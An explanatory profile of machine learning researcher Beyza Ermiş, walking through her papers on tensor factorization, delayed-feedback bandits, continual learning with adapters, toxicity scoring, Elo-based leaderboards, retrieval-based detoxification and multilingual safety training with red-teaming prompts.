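# Beyza Ermiş: Research on Multilingual AI Safety and the Reliability of AI Leaderboards

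## Career and research before Cohere, 2012–2022

Beyza Ermiş (spelled "Ermis" in most of her papers) is a machine learning researcher. Her recent work is on the safety of language models in languages other than English and the reliability of the scores people use to compare models. She received her doctorate from Boğaziçi University in Istanbul in 2020. She was working at Amazon in Berlin by 2020, stayed until at least 2022, and then moved to Cohere Labs, which BetaKit describes as the non-profit research division of the Toronto AI company Cohere (*Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*). There she co-wrote *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), on harms that differ between cultures, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the public ranking Chatbot Arena.

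Ermiş spent a decade on more technical questions, mostly about how to make good predictions from incomplete data, before turning to multilingual AI safety and the reliability of AI leaderboards. Developers have concentrated their safety work on English, so a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with it in another language. Choices that people base on an unreliable leaderboard are unreliable too.

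### Link prediction and privacy

The earliest paper in dblp's *Beyza Ermis* bibliography is about link prediction, the task of guessing missing connections from known ones. For example, a purchase links a customer to an item, and recommending another item means predicting a link not yet recorded.

In *Link Prediction via Generalized Coupled Tensor Factorisation*, Ermis, Acar and Cemgil (2012) tested link prediction on GPS records covering 146 users, 168 places and 5 activities. They arranged the records as a tensor, a table with more than two dimensions. The entry $X(i,j,k)$ is 1 if user $i$ does activity $k$ at place $j$. The table held less than 1% of the possible links.

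Factorization fills the gaps on the assumption that a few hidden traits explain the whole table. In the simpler of the two models that the authors used,

$$X(i,j,k) \approx \sum_r A(i,r)\,B(j,r)\,C(k,r).$$

Each user gets a short row of numbers in $A$, each place a row in $B$, and each activity a row in $C$. The predicted link is strong where the three rows match. This method fails for a new user, who has no recorded activities from which to estimate a row. Ermiş and her coauthors therefore factorized the main table together with a table of how often each user visited each place and a table of the points of interest at each place. The first two tables share the user rows in $A$, so a person's visits help predict what that person does.

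The coupled models beat the single-table models at every level of missing data tested, from 40% to 95%. Above 80%, the single-table models could not find a solution. The coupled models also produced predictions for users whose activity data the authors had deleted entirely. The authors acknowledge that this is one fairly small data set. In *A Bayesian Tensor Factorization Model via Variational Inference for Link Prediction* (2014), Ermiş and Cemgil later replaced the single best estimate of each hidden trait with a probability distribution over possible values. They reported better predictions on several real data sets.

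The Bayesian approach was also useful for privacy. In her 2020 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian approaches for privacy preserving data sharing*, supervised by Ali Taylan Cemgil, Ermiş considered the case where different parties hold the tables and cannot simply pool them. She used differential privacy as the standard of protection, which roughly means that someone who sees the output should hardly be able to tell whether any one person's record was in the data. The usual method is to add noise. But drawing a random sample from the plausible answers, instead of reporting the best one, already introduces noise, and Ermiş used that noise to obtain a provable guarantee. She then extended the idea to neural networks through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

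### Recommendations with late feedback

Ermiş was the fifth of six authors on a paper about learning from delayed feedback, a problem that any online shop has. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, such as which product to show, and observes the result. It has to balance trying new options against repeating the ones that work. In a shop, a purchase may come hours or days later, and a customer who decides against buying sends no signal, so the algorithm cannot distinguish that customer from one who may still buy.

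Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, dealt with this by fixing a waiting window of $m$ rounds. If no purchase arrives within that window, the algorithm counts the display as a failure and ignores any later purchase. This biases the estimates, making each one $\tau_m$ times the true purchase rate, where $\tau_m$ is the probability that the delay is no longer than the window. Because this factor is the same for every product, the bias doesn't change their ranking. With $\tau_m = 0.5$, true rates of 10% and 6% are estimated as 5% and 3%.

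This depends on the authors' stated assumption that the delay is unrelated to the product shown. If people take longer over expensive items, a short window will make those items look worse than they are.

The authors also proved how much waiting can increase regret, the total loss compared with always picking the best option. Over $T$ rounds, with $d$ numbers describing each option, regret grows at most in proportion to $d\sqrt{T}/\tau_m$ (ignoring logarithmic factors), plus a smaller term proportional to $m$. A short window therefore raises this bound by lowering $\tau_m$, and a long one raises it by increasing $m$. They also showed that some dependence on $\tau_m$ is unavoidable, but their lower bound contains only $1/\sqrt{\tau_m}$, and they suspected that their upper bound was looser than necessary.

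The 2020 conference version lists Ermiş's affiliation as Amazon, Berlin. The first version, under a different title, dates from July 2018, so she was working with Giovanni Zappella and Michael Brückner, two of her later Amazon colleagues, before she finished her doctorate.

### Continual learning at Amazon

Her main work at Amazon was on continual learning, which means training a model on a sequence of tasks without losing what it learned before. This matters for models that have to keep learning after release. For example, a newspaper could take BERT, a language model already trained on general text, and fine-tune it, or train it further, on a few hundred tagged articles so that it labels stories as "sport" or "politics". When a new topic such as COVID-19 appears, the newspaper has to teach the model the new label without making it worse at applying the old ones.

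Ordinary fine-tuning does badly here because every task uses the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Training on a new tag changes the weights to reduce errors on the new articles. The old articles are no longer in the training data, so nothing stops these changes from ruining the model's performance on the old tags. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens quickly. When Ermis, Zappella and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned all of BERT on one tag after another in *Memory Efficient Continual Learning with Transformers*, the model performed well only for the first two or three tags.

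One known remedy is to freeze BERT's weights and give each task its own adapters, small trainable modules inside each layer of the network. An adapter reduces the layer's 768 numbers to 48, applies a simple nonlinear function, and expands the result back to 768. Each adapter has about 75,000 weights, so two in each of BERT's 12 layers add about 1.8 million per task, compared with 110 million for BERT itself. Because tasks don't share adapters, training on a new task cannot worsen performance on an old one.

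However, the adapters accumulate as tasks are added, which is a problem for a company running the model on fixed hardware. Sixty tasks need 108 million extra weights, roughly doubling the model's size. AdapterFusion, the strongest existing method in the comparison, also has to keep every adapter because it combines several tasks' adapters to improve accuracy.

Ermiş and her four co-authors proposed Adaptive Distillation of Adapters (ADA), which caps the number of stored adapters at a chosen size $K$. For each new task it works as follows:

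1. Train a new adapter on the task, along with a "head", a tiny output layer that turns the network's features into a yes or no for that tag. BERT stays frozen.
2. If the pool holds fewer than $K$ adapters, store the new one and stop.
3. If the pool is full, score each stored adapter by how informative its features are about the new task's labels, and select the highest scorer.
4. Merge the selected adapter and the new one into a single fresh adapter by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of others.
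5. Put the merged adapter in the old one's place, and record which tasks now use it.

Distillation in step 4 needs no labels. Take a stored set $D$ of example inputs, run them through the existing adapters, and write down the raw scores that come out. Then adjust the merged adapter $\Phi_c$ until its scores are as close as possible:

$$\min_{\Phi_c} \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big(f_{\text{existing}}(x) - f_{\text{merged}}(x)\big)^2.$$

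Each old tag keeps its own output head unchanged, and only the features beneath it come from a new source. The merged adapter is the same size as either of the two it replaces, so the total stays fixed.

For step 3, Ermiş and her colleagues tried LEEP and TransRate, two scores that other researchers had designed to predict how well a model will transfer to a new task. TransRate measures the mutual information between an adapter's features and the new labels, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They admitted that they knew of no clear relation between transfer and forgetting, but they tested their intuition that the two should go together.

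The tests used 20 tags for research abstracts, 20 for Reuters news stories and 60 for Wikipedia articles. Each tag had 100 training examples, effectively half of them positive, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives accuracy after training on the last tag, averaged over all tags.

| Method | Adapters kept | Abstracts (20 tags) | Reuters (20 tags) | Wikipedia (60 tags) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
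| Separate adapters | one per tag | 87.2% | 91.8% | 84.7% |
| AdapterFusion | one per tag | 90.5% | 95.7% | 86.7% |
| ADA, pool of 1 | 2 | 77.2% | 82.5% | 77.0% |
| ADA, pool of 4, LEEP | 5 | 86.7% | 94.7% | 84.2% |
| ADA, pool of 4, TransRate | 5 | 89.8% | 95.1% | 85.8% |

With TransRate, ADA came within one percentage point of AdapterFusion on all three collections, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On the Wikipedia tags it did so with 5 adapters, including the newly trained one, instead of 60, which cut the added weights by a factor of twelve. The whole model shrank less, from about 218 million weights to 119 million, because BERT itself accounts for most of the remaining weights.

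ADA also made predictions about five times as fast as AdapterFusion on the Reuters data, because it runs only one adapter at a time. Training took slightly longer, by 5.6% with TransRate on the Wikipedia tags.

Putting everything into a single adapter lowers the score by about 9 to 13 points compared with a pool of four using TransRate, so distillation alone does not prevent forgetting. Extra capacity explains only part of the gap. A pool of four still did better than a single adapter of equal total capacity when the adapter was chosen deliberately, but not reliably when it was chosen at random. The selection step is therefore useful, even without a theory of why it works.

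With a pool of four, ADA's performance began to decline after about 150 tasks in a 200-task test, although it did not with a pool of eight. The method is always given the identity of the current task, which suits tagging, where one can ask "is this about sport?" separately for each tag, but suits a general assistant much less. In these experiments, ADA also kept 500 unlabelled inputs from earlier tasks, or 1,000 for Wikipedia. Ermiş and her colleagues suggested that outside or synthetic data could replace these inputs, but did not test this.

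*Continual Learning with Transformers for Image Classification* (Ermis, Zappella and colleagues, 2022), a companion workshop paper, applied the method to images. ADA again matched AdapterFusion on yes-or-no tasks. On tasks with five classes each, its accuracy declined after a number of tasks, which Ermis and her colleagues attributed to the adapters running out of capacity.

### The move to Cohere

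Ermiş's move to Cohere can be dated only roughly from her papers. Both of her 2022 papers list her at Amazon Web Services, and her first paper with Sara Hooker, the former head of Cohere's research lab, appeared in April 2023. In November 2025, BIFOLD's *Bliss Speaker Series # 24* (2025) introduced her as a Senior Research Scientist at Cohere. Her Hugging Face profile, *Beyza Ermis*, still listed her as a member of Cohere Labs in mid-2026 and showed an update to one of the lab's data sets that May. This is the latest dated evidence of her affiliation, and it does not confirm where she works at the end of 2026.

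At Cohere, Ermiş moved from studying models that label text to studying models that write it, which are harder to score. One property to measure is toxicity, which means rude, hateful or threatening content. For example, a model might continue the opening "My new neighbours are" with "friendly" or with an ethnic slur, and an automatic classifier would give the slur a much higher toxicity score.

Quality is even harder to measure, because a letter of complaint has no single correct version. Researchers can show people two models' letters and ask which is better, but that is slow and expensive. Many instead use a judge model, a language model that reads both letters and picks one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. If the judge prefers model A's letter to model B's in 60 cases out of 100, A has a win rate of 60% against B. A win rate means little unless the opponent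 is named, and it reflects any biases the judge has.

Nearly all of this later work is collaborative, and Ermiş's place in the author lists limits how much of it anyone can credit to her. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it. *From One to Many*, a paper on toxicity in several languages, lists Ermiş first of four authors in the conference record (Ermis, Pozzobon and colleagues, 2024) but last in the preprint (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024). Either position suggests a leading role. Her share of the other papers is harder to judge. Her author page in the ACL Anthology, *Beyza Ermis*, lists her third of seven on *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* and 22nd of 23 on *Global MMLU*, a test of knowledge across 42 languages. She is 11th of 13 on *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

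There is little on record of Ermiş speaking for herself, and interviews with her are hard to find. The BIFOLD notice advertises her 45-minute talk in Berlin, "Scaling AI Safety Across Cultures and Languages". Bilkent University's *Training Your Own State-of-the-Art Models & Building Aya Expanse* announces a talk with her colleague Ahmet Üstün about a family of multilingual models from Cohere. Neither notice reports what she argued, so the opinions in the Cohere papers are best read as those of the author groups.

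## Measuring and reducing toxic text, 2023 to mid-2024

At Cohere, Ermiş began with two 2023 papers that examined tools researchers were already using to compare language models: an automatic toxicity score and a rating system borrowed from chess. She and her colleagues also worked on making models less toxic, first in English and then in nine languages, and had to judge the results with the same toxicity score they had criticised.

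### A toxicity score that changes over time

The Perspective API is a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It scores text from 0 to 1, estimating how likely readers are to find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Researchers usually count text that scores above 0.5 as toxic. Jigsaw retrains the classifier to fix its weaknesses, but doesn't announce every change or let users call an older version.

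In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how much changes to a toxicity-scoring API affect published results. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test whether a model continues them in a toxic way. The scores published with the data set date from 2020 or earlier. When they rescored the same openings in February 2023, the number counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

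Many of the changes look like improvements. The score for an opening about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, while some obscene compound words that the old version had missed now scored high. But even an improved classifier makes comparisons unreliable when a table mixes old and new scores.

This was happening in HELM, a benchmark that adds new models as they come out but kept the toxicity scores each model received when it joined. In April 2023, about six months after HELM's launch, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text from all 37 models. The benchmark's main toxicity measure, the fraction of outputs that count as toxic, changed for 13 models. This produced 24 changes of rank, since a model that moves up pushes others down. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd. It moved that far on 1.7 percentage points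 because many models were nearly tied, so the ranks were already fragile. Cohere's models held the top places and hardly moved, and all four authors worked at Cohere or its research lab.

The effect was larger in research on reducing toxicity, where researchers often copy competitors' scores from earlier papers. A common measure is expected maximum toxicity (EMT), which is the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. UDDIA, a method published only a few months earlier, had a reported EMT of 33.2%, but rescoring the same text gave 23.6%. The UDDIA paper had taken its competitors' scores from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything together, UDDIA compared less well with the others than it had on publication.

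They recommended that researchers publish their models' outputs along with the date of scoring, and always rescore older outputs before comparing results. They also recommended that benchmarks such as HELM keep a fixed control set of texts, rescore it whenever they add a model, and rescore every earlier model if the control scores have changed. They asked the people who run such APIs to number their versions and tell users about updates.

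Researchers will soon be unable to follow the advice on rescoring, because the API stays active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, they cite the HELM rescoring as evidence that results from different times were never comparable. They point out that the shutdown makes the problem permanent, because nobody will be able to recover or check a score. They have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing text snippets, but this archive can't score a new model's output.

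### Chess ratings for language models

Researchers often rank language models by converting people's votes between pairs of answers into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works. Ermiş was the third of its five authors.

Each model has a rating $R$. Before a comparison between models A and B, their ratings imply an expected score for A:

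$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After the vote, A's rating becomes

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. The constant $K$ sets how far one result can move a rating.

Suppose both models start at 1400 and $K$ is 32. A wins the first comparison. Its expected score was 0.5, so it gains 16 points and rises to 1416, while B falls to 1384. Then B wins the second. A was the slight favourite, with an expected score of 0.546, so it loses 17.5 points and falls to 1398.5, while B rises to 1401.5. Each model has won once, but B is ahead only because it won last.

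Giving recent results more weight makes sense for chess players, who may improve or decline, but little sense for a fixed model, because the order of the votes contains no information about its quality.

Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models, then recalculated the ratings with the same results in different orders. When one model won at least 60% of comparisons, a single order gave a stable ranking. When the models were close to even, their ratings kept crossing, and a high $K$ made this worse. Averaging the ratings over 100 or more orders largely removed the instability. Human votes on 400 prompts showed a similar pattern. Two versions of the Dolly model, which split the votes 51% to 49%, had volatile ratings in a single order and steadier ones after averaging, provided $K$ was fairly small.

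However, averaging doesn't make up for too few votes. If A's true chance of beating B is 51%, B will still win more of the 1,000 comparisons about a quarter of the time, and reshuffling the votes doesn't change the totals.

The paper also tested transitivity, the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Leaderboards depend on it because they can't collect enough votes on every pair of models. It could fail if, for example, voters chose A over B for accuracy, B over C for style, and C over A for brevity. No list of ratings can represent such a cycle, since one of the three has to come last.

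The paper concludes that transitivity is not guaranteed, but in its simulations the ratings only swapped neighbours of nearly equal strength. A played B and B played C, and the test was whether the final ratings put all three in the right order. In one scenario, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. With $K=1$, the ratings averaged over 100 match orders wrongly put C (1361) above B (1343). With $K=16$ the ranking was correct, and the paper suggests that $K=1$ updates the ratings too slowly. A never fell below C in any of the reported simulations. The human votes couldn't have revealed a cycle either, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because they contain no three models that were all compared with one another.

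They advised averaging over at least 100 orders, using a small $K$ for close models and a larger one when there is a clear winner, and not inferring the result of a comparison that nobody has run. The Bradley-Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses, does not depend on the order of the votes because it fits them all at once.

### Goodtriever

The other half of the 2023 work tried to reduce toxicity. One approach is to fine-tune the model on clean text, but this has to be repeated as insults change. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *Goodtriever*, left the model's weights alone and gave it two searchable collections of examples, one toxic and one non-toxic. Goodtriever works as follows:

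1. Take online comments that people have already labelled as toxic or non-toxic. For each word in a comment, store the word together with a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the text before it. Toxic comments go into one datastore and non-toxic comments into the other.
2. While the model is writing, compute the same kind of vector for the text so far, and find the 1,024 nearest vectors in each datastore.
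3. Let each of these neighbours vote for the word that followed it, with closer neighbours counting for more. The votes give two sets of next-word probabilities, $p^+$ from the non-toxic datastore and $p^-$ from the toxic one.
4. Combine them with the model's own probabilities, $p_{LM}$:

$$p(w) \propto p_{LM}(w)\left(\frac{p^+(w)}{p^-(w)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

A word becomes more likely if it follows similar openings more often in non-toxic text than in toxic text. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of this effect, and the authors mostly used 2. Before combining the predictions, they discard the model's least likely words so that the datastores can't make nonsensical words likely.

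Take the opening "My new neighbours are", with three candidate words and invented probabilities:

| Next word | Model alone | Non-toxic datastore | Toxic datastore | Ratio squared | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 40% | 50% | 25% | 4.00 | 67.2% |
| noisy | 30% | 40% | 25% | 2.56 | 32.3% |
| idiots | 30% | 10% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.5% |

For "idiots", the ratio is 0.10/0.50 = 0.2, and its square is 0.04. Multiplying by the model's 0.30 gives 0.012. The same calculation gives 1.600 for "friendly" and 0.768 for "noisy", and dividing each result by the total of 2.380 gives the last column. The probability of "idiots" falls to about 0.005, although the model alone gave it the same probability as "noisy".

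The main competing method was DExperts, which uses the same formula but gets $p^+$ and $p^-$ from two additional language models, one fine-tuned on non-toxic text and one on toxic text. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the large version of GPT-2 had an EMT of 0.39. Goodtriever reduced this to 0.22 and DExperts to 0.21. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 25% to 4% with Goodtriever and to 2% with DExperts. Goodtriever also lowered EMT in two other model families. The smallest reduction was 24%, in a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model.

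Goodtriever roughly matched the best existing method, and its advantage was speed. It took 0.0189 seconds to generate 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), 43% less than DExperts at 0.0334 seconds, but was still 77% slower than GPT-2 on its own. It also used a third as many parameters as DExperts, not counting its datastores, which held about 51 million tokens.

EMT also worked with much smaller datastores. With about 600,000 toxic and 900,000 non-toxic tokens, it reached 0.18, better than with the full human-labelled collection. That result is hard to interpret because the Perspective API both labelled the examples in the small datastores and scored the final output. Some of the gain may come from matching how the API rates toxicity.

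The paper then tested what happens when new kinds of toxicity arrive over time, which is close to the continual learning problem Ermiş had worked on at Amazon. It sorted toxic comments into five groups, about politics, Muslims, race, LGBTQ people and Christians, and added one group at a time. Goodtriever only has to store the new examples, so it can't forget the old ones. The table gives EMT on toxic prompts, averaged over all five groups after the last one was added.

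| Method | Final EMT |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.63 |
| DExperts, fine-tuned on each new group in turn | 0.46 |
| Goodtriever | 0.40 |
| DExperts, retrained on all groups so far at every step | 0.37 |

Goodtriever nearly matched full retraining with much less effort. But the test is only a limited approximation of how language changes over time, because all five groups came from one existing collection of comments.

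### From English to nine languages

In *From One to Many*, Pozzobon and colleagues compared the same two methods in English, Italian, French, Portuguese, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Korean. They classed the last three as mid-resource languages, meaning that less text is available in them. Because they had no native toxicity data for these three, they machine-translated 3,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic English comments. The base model was mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters.

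Raw toxicity scores are not comparable between languages. When the authors translated 50 hateful English sentences into Portuguese and checked the translations by hand, 34 of them scored higher in Portuguese. "I say I like women, but I don't" scored 0.31 in English and 0.67 in Portuguese. They therefore reported how far each method reduced EMT relative to the unmodified model in the same language:

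| Languages tested | Data | Goodtriever | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six high-resource | original comments | 38% | 28% |
| Six high-resource | translated | 44% | 32% |
| Three high-resource, three mid-resource | translated | 36% | 24% |
| The three mid-resource languages alone | translated | 31% | 12–13% |

Translated data did better than original comments, which is odd because there was less of it and translation tends to make toxic text milder. In a separate check on 1,000 toxic English comments, translation lowered the toxicity scores in every language except Portuguese. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that Jigsaw had trained the Perspective API largely on comments translated from English. If so, translated examples resemble the scorer's training data, and a native speaker might not notice the same benefit.

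Better translation didn't reliably help either. In tests of three translation models, toxicity fell in Portuguese as translation quality rose, but the mid-quality model gave the best results overall in Russian, Arabic and Hindi.

Retrieval's clear advantage over fine-tuning in the table depends on the data. In those translated tests, every language received translations of the same English comments. When each language received a different set, DExperts' reduction in the mid-resource languages rose from about 12% to 43%, above Goodtriever's 31%. Goodtriever did better with the shared set. Fine-tuning changes weights that all the languages use, so a new example in one language can help the others, whereas Goodtriever has to find a similar example in its datastore. On these figures, fine-tuning looks like the better choice for someone with plenty of varied comments to translate.

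The continual test added six high-resource languages one at a time and measured cross-lingual transfer, meaning how much each addition lowered toxicity in the other five. In the ordering that began with English, DExperts lowered EMT in the other languages by a combined 0.28, compared with 0.09 for Goodtriever. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning transfers better between languages. The second ordering, which began with French, supports this less well, since the combined gains over all six additions were 0.59 for DExperts and 0.62 for Goodtriever. There is stronger evidence that DExperts is more sensitive to order, as its EMT in each language differed by an average of 0.10 between the two orderings, compared with 0.03 for Goodtriever. The researchers rebuilt both systems at every step with all the languages added so far, so the test did not measure forgetting.

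Model size made little difference to Goodtriever's effect. It lowered EMT from 0.44 to 0.28 on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and from 0.46 to 0.30 on a 13-billion-parameter version. More than doubling the datastore lowered the larger model's EMT only slightly further, to about 0.29. The paper does not report DExperts results at that size.

All these reductions were measured with Perspective scores, and there is reason to doubt that people would see equally large improvements. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained. They also found that detoxified models became worse at handling text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. Pozzobon and colleagues acknowledged that they had not checked whether Goodtriever has this side effect.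 The multilingual prompts were English templates translated with Google Translate, some with distinctly American references. The languages could only be chosen from the 18 that Perspective supports, which excluded those with the least data.

The results also come from older models. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and mGPT from 2022, and both simply continue a text. Neither paper tested the methods on chat assistants already trained to refuse harmful requests, so the percentages can't be applied to current systems. Goodtriever also needs a model's internal vectors and full next-word probabilities, which companies selling a closed model usually don't provide. Toxicity covers only part of what makes an answer harmful, so polite, clear instructions for poisoning someone could get a very low score.

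## Safety and evaluation across languages, 2024–2026

In 2024 Ermiş and her colleagues moved from toxicity scores to a broader test of whether a model gives harmful answers to harmful requests. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) applied this test across languages and tried to train a model to do better on it.

### Global and local harm

They paid native speakers of English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Serbian and Filipino to write red-teaming prompts, which test whether a model will produce harmful content. The resulting Aya Red-teaming data set has 7,419 prompts covering nine kinds of harm, such as self-harm, hate speech and violence. Anyone can download it from Cohere Labs' *Aya Datasets* page.

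The writers also labelled each prompt as global or local. Global harm is recognisable almost everywhere, as in a Spanish prompt about how many laundry capsules the user would have to eat to commit suicide. Local harm is recognisable only to someone who knows a particular culture or history. For example, a Filipino prompt about why the Badjao shouldn't be educated may look like an odd question about schools to a reader who doesn't know that they are an Indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out. About a third of the prompts are local, though the share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

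These labels are rough. The guidelines classed a question about consuming marijuana as local because many countries allow it, which is a difference in law more than in culture. According to the guidelines, many earlier submissions also had the wrong label.

### Fine-tuning and DPO

Aakanksha and colleagues started with an early 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23, a multilingual model from Cohere that had not been optimised for safety. They trained it in six of the eight languages, leaving out Serbian and Filipino.

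The human-written prompts were too few for training and came without answers, so the team generated more data:

1. Take 100 prompts in each language as seeds, half global and half local.
2. Have Command R+, a larger Cohere model, rewrite them into many variants.
3. Have Command R+ and a larger version of Aya 23 each answer every variant.
4. Ask GPT-4 which of the two answers is better.

This produced 5,457 safety examples. The team expected a model trained only on these to get worse at ordinary tasks, so they added 30,000 general examples. They call the combined set the 15% safety mixture.

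Supervised fine-tuning uses only the better answer, $y_+$, and trains the model to make it more likely in response to the prompt $x$. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also uses the worse answer, $y_-$. For each answer $y$ it tracks the ratio

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO began. The ratio therefore measures how much more likely training has made that answer. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

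$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_+)}{\rho(y_-)}\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy.

At the start both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.626. The loss depends on the gap between the two answers, so DPO can reduce it by making the worse answer less likely as well as by making the better one more likely.

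The table shows the results with the 15% mixture, averaged over the six languages. For the harm test, the team translated the English prompts into the other five languages so that the requests were the same in every language. The win rate is against the original model on 200 general questions. GPT-4 judged the responses in both tests.

| Training | Harmful answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | – |
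| Fine-tuning on an answer picked at random from each pair | 21.0% | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the better answer | 13.6% | 67.4% |
| DPO without fine-tuning first | 22.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the better answer, then DPO | 14.2% | 71.0% |

Fine-tuning followed by DPO cut harmful answers by 54.7% and won 71% of comparisons on general questions. Fine-tuning alone cut harmful answers by 56.6% and won 67.4% of comparisons. The authors prefer the combination for its balance, but fine-tuning accounted for the entire reduction in harmful answers, and DPO improved results on general questions only modestly. Most of the combined model's extra wins replaced ties, since it still lost 26.1% of its comparisons, against 27.0% for fine-tuning alone.

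Translation also got worse, with the score for translating into English falling from 37.8 to 32.5 after fine-tuning and to 29.5 after DPO. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's phrase "minimal degradation in general performance", although the paper reports the fall and attributes it to a lack of translation examples in the training data.

### Do local examples teach more?

Most surprisingly, with DPO after fine-tuning, training a model only on local harms cut global harms by 77.8%, while training one only on global harms cut them by 66.2%. Both models were tested on human-written prompts. If this holds up, culturally specific examples are worth collecting even for a developer who only cares about global harms.

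This advantage is uncertain. It was much smaller with fine-tuning alone, at 69.5% against 64.8%. Training on both kinds of examples with DPO gave only 64.3%, so adding global examples removed the gain. The authors don't explain why, or report how much the figures vary between training runs.

### How well the results hold up

GPT-4 picked the better answers for training and also judged the final model, much as the Perspective API had labelled data and scored outputs in the Goodtriever work. Aakanksha and colleagues therefore asked native speakers to rate a sample of the answers. By GPT-4's ratings, DPO after fine-tuning reduced the share of harmful answers from 30.8% to 14.4%, a fall of about 53%. By the native speakers' ratings, the share fell from 56.7% to 30.5%, or about 46%.

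The improvement is real, but native speakers still judged nearly a third of the answers harmful, twice the share that GPT-4 did. GPT-4 must have missed at least half of the answers they considered harmful. The paper describes the agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters as high, at 80% for this model, but two judges will often agree when most answers are harmless. The human raters also found fine-tuning alone safer than the combination, judging 25.6% of the fine-tuned model's answers harmful.

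The reduction in harm varied widely between languages. On the human-written prompts, harm fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi but by only 32.1% in French, and local harm in French rose. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which reports a reduction of at least 37% across languages. That figure doesn't match the translated prompts either, where the smallest reduction was about 42%, again in French. Harm in Hindi fell by only 43% on the translated prompts, which weakens the paper's suggestion that its methods especially help languages with little training data.

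It is also unclear whether the team kept the seed prompts out of the test. In one place they describe the test data as held out from training, in another they describe it as the data set's unaltered prompts, and they document no split. If the seeds were included, they made up 600 of 5,404 prompts, or about 11%, too few to account for a halving of harm. Overlap can't explain the local-harm result either, because it would have favoured the model trained on global harms in a test of global harms.

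### Merging models

Mixing safety and general data requires choosing the proportions before training, and a bad choice means training again. An alternative is model merging, which combines the weights of separately trained models. In the simplest version, each weight in the merged model is an average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{safety}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{general}}.$$

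With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight that is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4 in the merged model. Changing the balance between the two models requires averaging again, but no new training.

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) compared this linear method and three others with the 15% mixture. SLERP follows an arc instead of a straight line between the two sets of weights. TIES ignores small changes from the original model and, where the models changed a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. DARE-TIES does the same after randomly discarding some changes. The experiments again started from Aya 23 and used GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the results after DPO.

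| Model | Reduction in harmful answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| General data only | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| 15% safety mixture | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear merge | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP merge | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES merge | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 55.9% | 78.5% |

The authors recommend SLERP, which beat the mixture by 3.1 points on safety and 7 on general performance. TIES gained 10.4 points over the mixture on safety but lost 7.4 on general performance. Merging's advantage may be partly due to tuning, since the authors tried several settings for the merges but only one ratio for the mixture. Merging also worked less well on models that had only been fine-tuned. On those models, it scored an average of 4.6 points below the mixture on safety, although SLERP was still slightly better than the mixture.

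Training on general data with no safety examples cut harm by 39%, so much of the improvement in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* probably came from ordinary good answers rather than the red-teaming prompts. After DPO, the model trained only on safety data beat the mixture on both measures. The trade-off that merging was supposed to solve therefore appeared only with fine-tuning alone, where the win rate fell from 70.0% with no safety data to 64.8% with only safety data.

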